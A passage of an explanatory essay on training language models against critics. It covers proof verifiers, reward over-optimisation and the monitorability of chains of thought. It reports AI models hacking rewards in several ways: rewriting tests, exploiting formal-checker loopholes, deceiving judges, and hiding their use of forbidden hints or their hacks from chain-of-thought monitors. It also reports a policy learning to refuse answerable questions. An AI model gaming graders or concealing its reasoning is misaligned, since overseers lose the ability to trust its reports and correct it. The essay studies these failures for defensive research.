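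R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where R_meta is the meta-verification score for the writer's critique of itself. The table works out some cases, assuming that meta-verification follows its instructions.

| Verifier's score | Writer's self-assessment | From the proof | From the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, naming the real faults | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1, no faults | 0 | 0 | 0 |
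| 0.5 | 0.5, naming the real faults | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1, no faults | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1, no faults | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5, inventing a fault | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |

For a given proof, an accurate self-assessment always receives a higher reward than a false claim of perfection. But fixing faults raises the reward more than admitting them. A fatally flawed proof with a fully accurate self-assessment receives 0.24, less than half the reward for a nearly correct proof that the writer wrongly calls perfect. A writer that can find a fault in its draft therefore gets the most reward by fixing it before answering. The self-assessment also helps on problems that are too hard for the writer. When every proof in a group scores 0, GRPO can't rank them by proof score, but the writer can still learn to recognise failure.

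The formula is less good at getting the writer to report doubt. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of getting a 1 from the verifier and a 40% chance of getting a 0. The middle factor averages 0.6 if the writer claims a 1, 0.5 if it claims 0.5, and 0.4 if it claims 0. The writer does best by declaring the proof perfect, so the reward favours a best guess and gives the writer no reason to report that it is only 60% sure.

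The formula also measures honesty by how closely the writer's score for its own proof matches the verifier's. Suppose the writer knows of a gap that the verifier misses. If it reports the gap and gives itself 0.5, it earns 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.5 = 0.88. If it leaves the gap out and gives itself 1, it earns 1, so the writer gets a higher reward for not reporting faults that the verifier can't detect.

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies rewarding a model for answering, without a certificate, that a statement is derivable, whether or not the answer is true. A model can learn to bluff under such a reward, although models that were better at producing certificates bluffed less. In DeepSeek's set-up, by contrast, a false claim of correctness lowers the writer's reward whenever the verifier finds the flaw, so the value of the self-assessment depends on how often the verifier finds such flaws.

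### Labelling new proofs by checking them many times

As the writer improves, its remaining errors become subtler, and the verifier needs new examples to keep up. Experts are slow and expensive, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n separate critiques of a new proof.
2. For each critique that reports a fault, the system runs m meta-verifications. The critique stands if a majority of them confirm it.
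3. If at least k of the critiques that gave the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score as its label.
4. If no reported fault stands, the proof gets a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure for the agreement.

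Repeated critiques are more likely to catch a subtle flaw. If each critique has a 10% chance of catching it, and the critiques are independent, at least one of 8 will catch it 57% of the time, and at least one of 64 will catch it 99.9% of the time. False alarms also accumulate. If each critique has a 2% chance of inventing a fault in a sound proof, at least one of 64 will do so 73% of the time, which is why the procedure needs meta-verification. But critiques from one model aren't really independent. If the verifier can't recognize some kind of error, its chance of catching that error stays close to zero however many critiques it writes. The flawed proof is then labeled 1, and the next verifier learns from that label to accept the same error.

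Taking a majority vote among the critiques would lose most of this advantage, because when nine critiques in ten miss a flaw, the majority misses it too. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting hardly changed a model's accuracy as a proof checker. Accuracy improved steadily with the number of critiques when they instead rejected a proof if any critique found a fault, a method they call pessimistic verification.

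In their best version, the checker reads the whole proof once, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. On 300 graded solutions to olympiad-level problems, GPT-5-mini rejected 84% of flawed proofs this way, up from about 68% with a single reading. It accepted 86% of sound proofs, down from 92%.

Some of that loss came from mistakes in the human grades. Huang and colleagues examined 20 proofs that graders had marked correct and GPT-5 had rejected. Nine had a critical error that the graders had missed, nine had a minor error, and the objections to the other two were baseless. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much weaker model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. Pessimistic verification therefore suits a critic that rarely invents faults, which is the property meta-verification trains for.

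### Who graded the results

For its competition results, DeepSeek combined the trained model with a large search. For each problem, the same model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, producing 4,096 critiques before any revision. It then revised the highest-scoring proofs in response to their critiques, stopping when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

Experts graded the model's final proofs from three competitions and its answers on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems. Shao and colleagues present the ProofBench results in a chart, and The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble* gives the percentages. DeepSeek graded the remaining tests with its own verifier.

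| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, an undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points (best human score: 90) | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench | 99.0% on the basic half, 61.9% on the advanced half | Experts |
| 91 in-house problems, one attempt per proof | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects | Own verifier |
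| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs | Own verifier |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini is the least convincing result. Of the three models, only DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to satisfy successive versions of the verifier that graded them, so part of its lead may come from having learned what that verifier rewards. The expert grades don't have this problem, and they show that training against a model's criticism can produce proofs that satisfy mathematicians at a level few people reach.

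These results don't show how much of the performance is due to training, because searching and revising help even without it. Huang and colleagues put Gemini 3 Pro through a loop of checking and revising on the same IMO problems, with no further training. Its score rose from 13 to 22 points out of 42, and it used nearly eight times as many tokens. That was a single run on six problems, but the gain is large enough to suggest that DeepSeek's search mattered a good deal.

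### What later verifiers added

In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH* (July 2026), Kong, Wu and colleagues tested the components of a verifier more systematically. Their benchmark has 245 proof problems at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level, and a separate set of 888 model-written proofs with detailed expert analyses. They also trained a 35-billion-parameter model as a verifier on about 2,000 expert-annotated proofs.

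Unlike DeepSeek's, their meta-verifier is given the expert's analysis of the proof, so it can penalise a critique for missing a fault as well as for inventing one. The analysis also makes critiques easier to judge, and the meta-verifier agreed with experts 96.7% of the time. But it only works on proofs that an expert has already analysed.

The table adds one ingredient at a time. Balanced F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two columns.

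| Verifier | Sound proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1% | 51.6% | 61.5 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 65.5% | 67.3% | 66.4 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 66.1% | 72.1% | 69.0 |
| With more difficult annotated proofs | 56.8% | 79.8% | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as sound examples | 81.4% | 77.0% | 79.1 |
| With eight readings that must all accept | 79.4% | 85.0% | 82.1 |
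| GPT-5.5 at its highest effort, for comparison | 63.2% | 80.0% | 70.6 |

Rewarding reasons raised balanced F1 by only 2.6 points, which could be due to chance on a test of 94 proofs. The biggest gain, 12.7 points, came from better-balanced training data. Most of the difficult proofs that experts annotated were wrong, so a verifier trained on them rejected proofs too readily. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs according to the experts' suggestions and adding about 1,200 of the repaired proofs to the training data.

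Two other projects rewarded only verdicts and had different problems. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter judge this way, and its F1 score on proofs rose from 37 to 69 with their main prompt. They then gave it solutions to problems with numerical answers, half of them right. The share of accepted solutions that had the right answer was 60.4% before training and 62.6% after, a difference within the noise. They suspect that the judge had mostly learned to recognise badly justified writing.

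The data made such shortcuts possible. On one standard test set, a rule that rejected every proof for a problem containing the word "triangle", and accepted other proofs only if they contained three hyphens in a row, was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and the models that wrote the best proofs happened to separate sections with hyphens.

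Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, found that rewarding only the verdict could ruin the critiques, because a rambling or looping critique that ends in the right verdict still gets the full reward. Once such critiques appeared, training often collapsed within 5 to 10 updates. Yang and colleagues added a second model that cancels the reward for malformed text. It checks only how the critique reads, so unlike meta-verification, it wouldn't penalize a fluent description of a fault that doesn't exist.

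### Proof writing since then

On Kong and colleagues' benchmark, the best proof writer in July 2026 was GPT-5.5, which solved 64.5% of the undergraduate problems and 48.9% of the doctoral-exam problems, according to their trained verifier. Checking proofs was no easier than writing them. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96% of sound proofs but rejected only 38% of flawed ones. GPT-5.5 was stricter and rejected 73% of flawed proofs, but it also rejected 21% of sound ones, nearly always over minor issues such as leaving out something that proofs conventionally omit.

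The leading laboratories have since gone far beyond exam problems. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematics problems, many of them previously unsolved. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three of them the next day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on it. A single wrong sign can invalidate a proof, and a reader who follows only the general argument may well miss it.

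A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this risk. The author writes the proof in a formal language, and a program checks every step. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that about 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with Lean code, and that none of the three withdrawn ones did. Someone still has to confirm that the code states the right theorem. Around 38 of 290 Lean files don't even state their paper's main result, according to a passage from the same post quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026). Formal checkers can also have loopholes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that the pass rate of its Lean-writing model rose sharply during training because the model had learned to exploit gaps in the checking code. The researchers had to repair the reward.

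A proof can pass a formal check without helping people understand why the theorem is true. The most famous recent example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes it as about 17 million lines of Lean with no human-readable paper. *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the Lean community confirmed the proof the next day and declared "full confidence" in it. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true but will need years to understand why. A critic like DeepSeek's gives a weaker guarantee, but it works on proofs that people can read.

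### Why proofs suit the method

No critic that reads only the text can tell chain A from chain D in the lease example, but this limitation doesn't matter for proofs. If one model works out a valid proof and another recalls the same proof from a textbook, a critic is right to give both the same score. The goal is the written proof, and everything that makes it valid or invalid is on the page, so a good enough reader could in principle find every fault.

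DeepSeek's model reasons at length before it answers, but the verifier reads only the finished proof and the self-assessment that comes with it. The project therefore shows that criticism can improve a written argument, but it offers no evidence about what happens when a critic grades the private reasoning behind it.

Meta-verification can likewise check the self-assessment only against the written proof. It can examine a step that the writer admits lacks justification, but if a model admitted that it had taken its answer from a hint, a critic would have nothing in the text to compare the admission with. This kind of reward would then favor whatever the critic found believable.

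Proofs also give the critic a clear standard, because mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a mistake. They still make errors when they grade, and Mahdavi and colleagues cite an estimate of about 90% accuracy for the human labels in one large collection. But when GPT-5 rejected proofs that human graders had passed, Huang and colleagues could recheck each proof and settle who was right. Disputes over whether an essay is persuasive, or whether a business plan adequately accounts for risk, can't be settled this way. Researchers could still train a critic on experts' essay scores, but when the critic called a paragraph weak, a meta-verifier would often have no fact to check.

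Many fields lie in between, with real standards that developers can check only roughly. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a test case from access rules, which allow or block a software agent's actions. The rules are simple enough for a program to work out exactly which facts determine each decision. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain the decisions, using a rough verifier that checked only whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision. By the end of training, the rough verifier scored the explanations at 0.94, but their true score had fallen from 0.73 to 0.67. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight facts where three determined the outcome. The researchers could see the decline only because they had an exact answer to compare with, which developers working with medical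 or legal reasoning usually lack.

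## How a model learns to please the critic

The padded explanations from Arunkumar and colleagues' model are an example of over-optimisation, in which the critic's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stalls or falls. This can happen with any critic that makes mistakes, because training favours whatever scores well, even if the score is undeserved.

### Why the highest scores mislead

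A critic's score is the chain's true quality plus an error. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the error into random noise and bias, such as higher scores for long or self-congratulatory text. Even if the errors average zero over all chains, their average is positive among the highest-scoring ones. A chain can reach the top by being good or by getting an error in its favor, and most top chains have some of both.

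Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. If quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a chain with score s is

E[X | s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If quality and error vary equally, half of any gain in score is error. Quality still rises with the score, so a critic with only this kind of noise isn't harmful, but it produces less improvement than the score suggests.

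Quality falls only if the critic has a loophole, a kind of output that it badly overrates. Suppose one reasoning chain in 1,000 cites an impressive but imaginary lease clause, and the critic always scores such a chain 10 although its true quality is 0. For all other chains, quality and the critic's error both average 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. A developer samples several chains and keeps the one with the highest score.

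| Chains sampled | Average score of the winner | Its true quality | Share of the score that is error | True quality without the loophole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 | 1.6 | 61% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 89% | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 100% | 2.7 |

With 100 chains, the loophole does little damage because it rarely turns up. With 1,000, it turns up 63% of the time and is selected whenever it does, so the score nearly doubles while true quality halves. Reinforcement learning makes the same selection gradually, because each time the loophole earns an above-average score, the update makes it more common in the next batch.

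### The gold-judge test

Developers can detect over-optimisation only if they have some measure of true quality, and collecting enough human judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons between responses. They used these labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised a policy against each one while scoring the results with the gold model.

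The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score went on rising. The researchers measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the two (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ). The gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd) when they picked the best of n samples, and

R = d(α − β log d) when they used reinforcement learning.

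Here α sets the early gains, and β sets how quickly the small model becomes misleading as the policy moves away. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is gone. With reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their policies could improve further before the gold score fell. More training data also helped. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers have since found the same rise and fall in direct preference training.

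Later studies use the same method with newer judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. The panel's members agree with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another, but the study describes the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth.

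### How a policy finds the flaw

A critic may have many flaws that a policy never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a policy would exploit first. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a language model to check its answers against the known ones, and tracked 14 kinds of worthless answer that such checkers sometimes accept. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each kind and how often the checker accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get the expected number of undeserved rewards per step, which they call exposure.

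If an output makes up 2% of responses and the checker accepts it 60% of the time, its exposure is 256 × 0.02 × 0.6, or about 3.1. An output that makes up 1% of responses and that the checker accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3, so the policy should exploit it later, if at all. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the output with the highest exposure. The output that the checker accepted most often came first in only 6 of them.

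Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which fits the way GRPO computes advantages. If a worthless answer earns the only reward in a group of eight, its advantage is 2.65. If six of the eight answers earn the reward, each has an advantage of only 0.58.

Lyu and colleagues had to fine-tune the policy to produce these outputs more often, because it almost never produced them on its own and runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Their results therefore show which flaw a policy exploits first, but not how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

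A critic's errors also differ in whether a policy can learn a general behaviour from them. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". When a judge wrongly rewarded an individual answer, the policy mostly memorised that answer for that question, and only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

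When a judge was wrong about a whole category of questions, its error carried over almost completely to the policy trained with it. One strict judge rejected 11 of 12 correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The policy trained with it refused to answer 98% of the new questions of this type that it had previously answered correctly. It could still give nearly all of these capitals correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know". The policies also refused many questions whose answers their judges would have accepted. The study tested short answers, not chains of reasoning, and did not establish whether such errors spread in the same way in longer text.

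### Judges that reason before they score

A critic that thinks before giving a score might be harder to exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, which used a scale of 0 to 9 to rate responses to a wide range of user instructions. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters as judges on about 164,000 of these ratings.

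Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to reason first, by imitating the gold judge's written reasoning and then practising with GRPO, which rewarded scores close to the gold judge's. Three policies (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) then trained against the judges with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and the gold judge scored them on 1,000 new instructions.

The policies soon exploited every judge that scored immediately. Most eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the training judge, while their gold scores fell. A larger judge allowed a higher peak and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it. Giving the 14-billion-parameter judge a list of criteria that the gold judge had written for each instruction didn't prevent it either.

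When policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, by contrast, their scores from the training judge and the gold judge rose together, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge before policy training | Gold judge's final view of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, immediate score | 87.8 | Poor |
| 14B, immediate score, with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Poor |
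| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned without copying | 85.1 | Poor |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 86.0 | Poor |

(The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, multiplied by 100.)

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses was a poor predictor of how well it would work in training. The 14-billion-parameter judge agreed with the gold judge more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, but the policies trained with it did much worse.

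When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the policies trained with reasoning judges had learned to deceive judges instead of serving the user, even though the reasoning judges had solved the problem by the usual gold-judge test. The Llama policy did this consistently in the roughly 100 outputs they inspected. The researchers had already instructed the gold judge to mark down text designed to win a high score, and several rewritten versions of those instructions didn't help.

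The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 compared the responses on the creative writing half of Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark, where the Llama policy scored 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Gemini 2.5 and 92.4% for o3. The two Qwen policies scored much lower. The judges in the study all now have stronger successors, which could not be tested at the time.

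The comparison with judges that had not copied the gold judge's reasoning suggests that a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b probably also acquires some of its weaknesses, so a policy that learns to deceive the copy can also deceive the original. Liu and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from the same comparison, that detailed supervision of a judge's reasoning makes the judge more effective. Both may be true, but a rising gold score is good evidence of improvement only if the gold judge doesn't share the training judge's flaws.

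All three policies answered without a chain of thought, so applying these results to reasoning chains is an inference. It is reasonable when the critic's score is the whole reward, because the critic scores a chain as it would any other text. If developers also check the final answer against a known one, a policy has fewer opportunities to deceive, but it can still raise its reward by making its reasoning look better than it is.

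### Using the judge's favourite words

Evidence closer to reasoning comes from commercial document review. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems that check contracts and company policies. One language model rewrote the checking model's instructions, a judge scored the results, and the system kept changes that did not lower the score. This was prompt optimisation rather than training, since the models' parameters did not change.

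Among other things, the judge assessed whether the checking model's explanation of a problem agreed with a human reviewer's, and it gave a lot of weight to certain standard terms. The optimiser exploited this by having the checking model begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of those terms. Measured agreement in reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding problems did not change. The test sets for this kind of work had at most 19 cases, so the exact percentages mean little, but a jump of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

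Wahi also tuned a judge that rated software quality on a five-point scale. It exactly matched the human experts' ratings for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning, but matched the reference ratings for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes those 15, as the description of the labels suggests, the judge matched only about 41% of the others. Part of the drop may come from the labels, because a model calibrated on human ratings produced the reference ratings for 39 of the 54 directories. Even so, the tuning results alone would have led people to trust the judge far too much.

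Four rounds of revisions to the judge's marking criteria didn't help, and its agreement on the full set fell from 46.3% to 42.6%. Agreement rose to 51.9% only when the judge had to write its reasons before its score instead of after. That improvement is useful, but Liu and colleagues' policies showed that a policy can still deceive a judge that reasons first.

### Explanations that leave out the real reason

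Pleasing a critic can also make chains of thought less faithful. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model algebra problems along with a "math book" of solved examples. They included the solution to the current problem in the book but told the model not to use the book's solutions. In another task, they asked the model to choose "his" or "her" to complete a sentence about someone with a stated profession, and told it not to rely on stereotypes.

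The reward model received only the prompt and the response. It gave high scores to right answers and, when the prompt contained the instruction, low scores to responses that disclosed using the solutions. A model could therefore get the highest score by using the solutions without disclosing it. When the researchers sampled 16 responses to each algebra problem and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 93.3%, while the share of responses that disclosed using the solutions fell from 2.2% to 1.2%.

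They then trained the model with DPO on pairs ranked by the reward model. To find unfaithful explanations, they reran each question with the solution replaced by an unrelated one, or the profession replaced by a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if it didn't mention using the forbidden information and the answer was right (or stereotypical) only when that information was present.

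To remedy this, they made the same comparison during training. If removing the information changed the answer, then before the reward model scored the response, they added a sentence to it admitting that the model had used the book or a stereotype. In a narrower version, they added the sentence only if the original answer was also the right or stereotypical one. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations with the larger of their two reward models. "Majority" means they sampled 16 responses and used the majority result.

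| | Algebra, single response | Algebra, majority | Pronouns, single response | Pronouns, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.4 | 27.6 | 13.7 | 12.7 |
| After ordinary DPO | 24.8 | 39.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| DPO, sentence added if the answer changed | 29.1 | 34.6 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| DPO, narrower version | 25.6 | 34.3 | 12.1 | 15.2 |

Ordinary DPO clearly increased unfaithfulness in three of these four columns. It made almost no difference in the first column, which covers pronouns with the smaller reward model. Across both reward models, the remedy reduced unfaithful explanations in 14 of 16 comparisons with ordinary DPO, and both exceptions are in that first column. In algebra, the remedy usually reversed only part of the increase. Some of the cases counted as unfaithful may be due to chance, since any change to a prompt can change a model's answer.

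In the lease example, the same comparison could expose chain D, because removing the hint from its prompt could change its answer. But developers have to know in advance which information to remove. The researchers knew this in these tasks because they had added the information themselves.

A model's answer can also stop following from its reasoning when it is trained without a critic. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) rewarded models for right answers to multiple-choice mathematics problems in which the right option was always A. When they then shuffled the options, a 3-billion-parameter model often worked out the right number but chose a wrong option, usually A. A judge model found this in 66% of responses, compared with 6% after training on shuffled options. A stricter check that looked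 only for the right final number found it in 19%, compared with none. A critic that graded only the reasoning would approve of these responses, so it also needs to see the answer.

### How well the defences work

Using a stronger critic helps defend against this. Gao and colleagues' larger reward models allowed more real improvement, and Liu and colleagues' larger judges delayed the decline. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), policies tended to fool a judge less deeply if it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of judge and policy. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports that tricks learned against a 3-billion-parameter judge worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in training.

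A critic can be more accurate overall and still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two checkers of the same size, with accuracies of 97.9% and 93.3% on ordinary answers. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate checker in all three runs and the other in only one, because the more accurate checker accepted certain worthless answers much more often. Accuracy on a fixed test is weak evidence of accuracy on outputs that the test doesn't contain. *EvoRS* (2026) therefore recommends testing a critic on what the policy writes during training.

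Combining several critics works only if they make different mistakes. If three independent critics each accepted a certain kind of wrong answer 30% of the time, all three would accept it less than 3% of the time. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) found that critics' errors were far from independent. Zhou trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems using their own judgements as the reward, in a setting that suppressed their reasoning. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. A panel of three models from different families still accepted 55% of the resulting errors, even though all three had to accept an answer for it to pass. Training against the panel from the start didn't solve the problem.

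Yue and Vance had a similar result with a majority vote of five judges. Their two policies still lost 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals, because the judges shared the same doubts. Researchers have used groups of reward models against over-optimisation since at least *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). According to Yue and Vance, that work shows that groups reduce the problem but don't remove it. Meta-verification faces the same limit if both critics have the same blind spot.

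Developers can also retrain the critic as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the final gold score rises by βd log k. This assumes that α and β stay the same from stage to stage, which they did not test. Retraining doesn't remove the error that comes from ordinary noise.

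Collecting new human feedback for each stage is slow and costly, so *CARE* (2026) updates the critic's written criteria during training instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system called DR Tulu that keeps adding rules against exploits as they appear. But new exploits can keep appearing. In the dialogue study, the researchers blocked some simple tricks with filters and a reward based on length, and the policy found others. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a critic and a policy that adapt to each other may end up with the same blind spots. The evidence for retraining is therefore mostly a good theoretical argument and successes such as DeepSeek's proof checker, which works in a field with unusually clear standards.

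Early stopping limits how long a policy has to find a loophole, but developers need to know when to stop. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, and treated a widening gap between their scores as the warning sign. This check would have caught the policies trained against Liu and colleagues' immediate-scoring judges, but it would have missed the policies that deceived both judges, because both judges' scores rose together. The sudden acceleration in those scores might have been a reason to look more closely.

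A penalty for moving away from the starting model is a poor substitute for watching the gold score. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted much like early stopping and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance from the starting model. Liu and colleagues tried four penalty strengths with their 14-billion-parameter judge, and the policies exploited the judge at all four.

Checks that don't rely on a critic's impression of the text give stronger protection when available. StitchCUDA, a code-writing system described in the survey of criteria-based rewards, combines the critic's score with the result of running the program, so code that only looks good earns no net reward. For mathematics, Zhou used a reward that avoids anchoring the judge on the policy's answer, and it accepted no wrong answers throughout training.

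For everything else, having people read a sample of outputs remains one of the most effective and cheapest defences. Liu and colleagues discovered the deception by reading outputs that a strong judge and a popular benchmark had both rated highly. In one of Wahi's early runs, only a human audit caught that the optimiser had replaced a judge's marking criteria with a placeholder. The judge's output had become unreadable, the software had recorded a 3 for every missing rating, and the measured error had fallen from 0.96 to 0.92.

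Reading a small sample of outputs can reveal a trick that a policy relies on. If half of the outputs contain the trick, five random outputs will include at least one example 97% of the time. If only 1% contain it, a 95% chance of finding an example requires about 300 outputs. Readers also have to recognise the trick, and a chain of thought that hides what produced its answer may show no sign of it. Ferreira and colleagues could count such chains only because they reran the question without the forbidden information.

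## Whether a critic should grade private reasoning

When someone reads one of DeepSeek's proofs, or a tenant reads a model's explanation of a lease, the reasoning is the product. The reader wants a valid argument, so a critic that improves the text improves what the reader gets. Reasoning models also write private working before they answer, and users often see only a summary of it. Developers and their monitoring models read this working for signs of misbehaviour, such as a plan to cheat on a task. Training that makes the working look better can make it less reliable as evidence about the model.

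Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. In OpenAI's tests of monitorability, monitors that read the chain did far better than those that saw only the model's actions and final output. Longer chains were also easier to monitor.

Sometimes developers monitor the same working that users see, as when a tutoring program shows it to students. Developers can avoid grading that working by having the model write a separate explanation and grading only the explanation. DeepSeek's proof training and the second stage of deliberative alignment both graded only the finished text.

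### How a penalty for bad thoughts can backfire

Suppose a model has to write a program that passes a set of tests. Honest attempts pass 40% of the time. The model can also cheat by rewriting the tests, which always works, and it may or may not admit this in its chain of thought. Passing gives a reward of 1, and a critic that reads the chain of thought subtracts 0.8 if it finds an admission. At the start of training, 55% of attempts are honest, 40% cheat and admit it, and 5% cheat without admitting it.

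| Attempt | Average reward, chain not graded | Difference from the mean | Average reward, chain graded | Difference from the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.40 | −0.27 | 0.40 | +0.05 |
| Cheats and admits it | 1.00 | +0.33 | 0.20 | −0.15 |
| Cheats silently | 1.00 | +0.33 | 1.00 | +0.65 |

Without the critic, training encourages cheating but doesn't favour silent cheating over open cheating, so most of it stays visible. With the critic, silent cheating has by far the largest advantage. The early results still look like a success, because open cheating becomes rarer and honest work more common. Once silent cheating is common enough to lift the average reward above 0.4, training starts to discourage honest work too, and the model ends up cheating silently nearly all the time.

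As with Lyu and colleagues' loopholes, the outcome depends on whether the policy, in any of its attempts, cheats without saying so in its reasoning. If it never does, the same penalty trains it to work honestly.

OpenAI reported in March 2025 that training a model against a monitor that read its chain of thought could lead the model to keep misbehaving but no longer reveal it there.

Google has since described a similar case in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. The company re-examined a small training run, separate from its production models, in which the reward had put pressure on the chain. It looked for reward hacking, or earning the reward in a way the developers did not intend. Over the run, solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, while words about hacking became 61% less common.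 The share of hacks not mentioned in the chain rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 46 while openly described ones fell from 89 to 80, so silent hacks would account for the whole increase. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the chain of thought, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the grading caused the model to mention its hacks less often, but one small run and one comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

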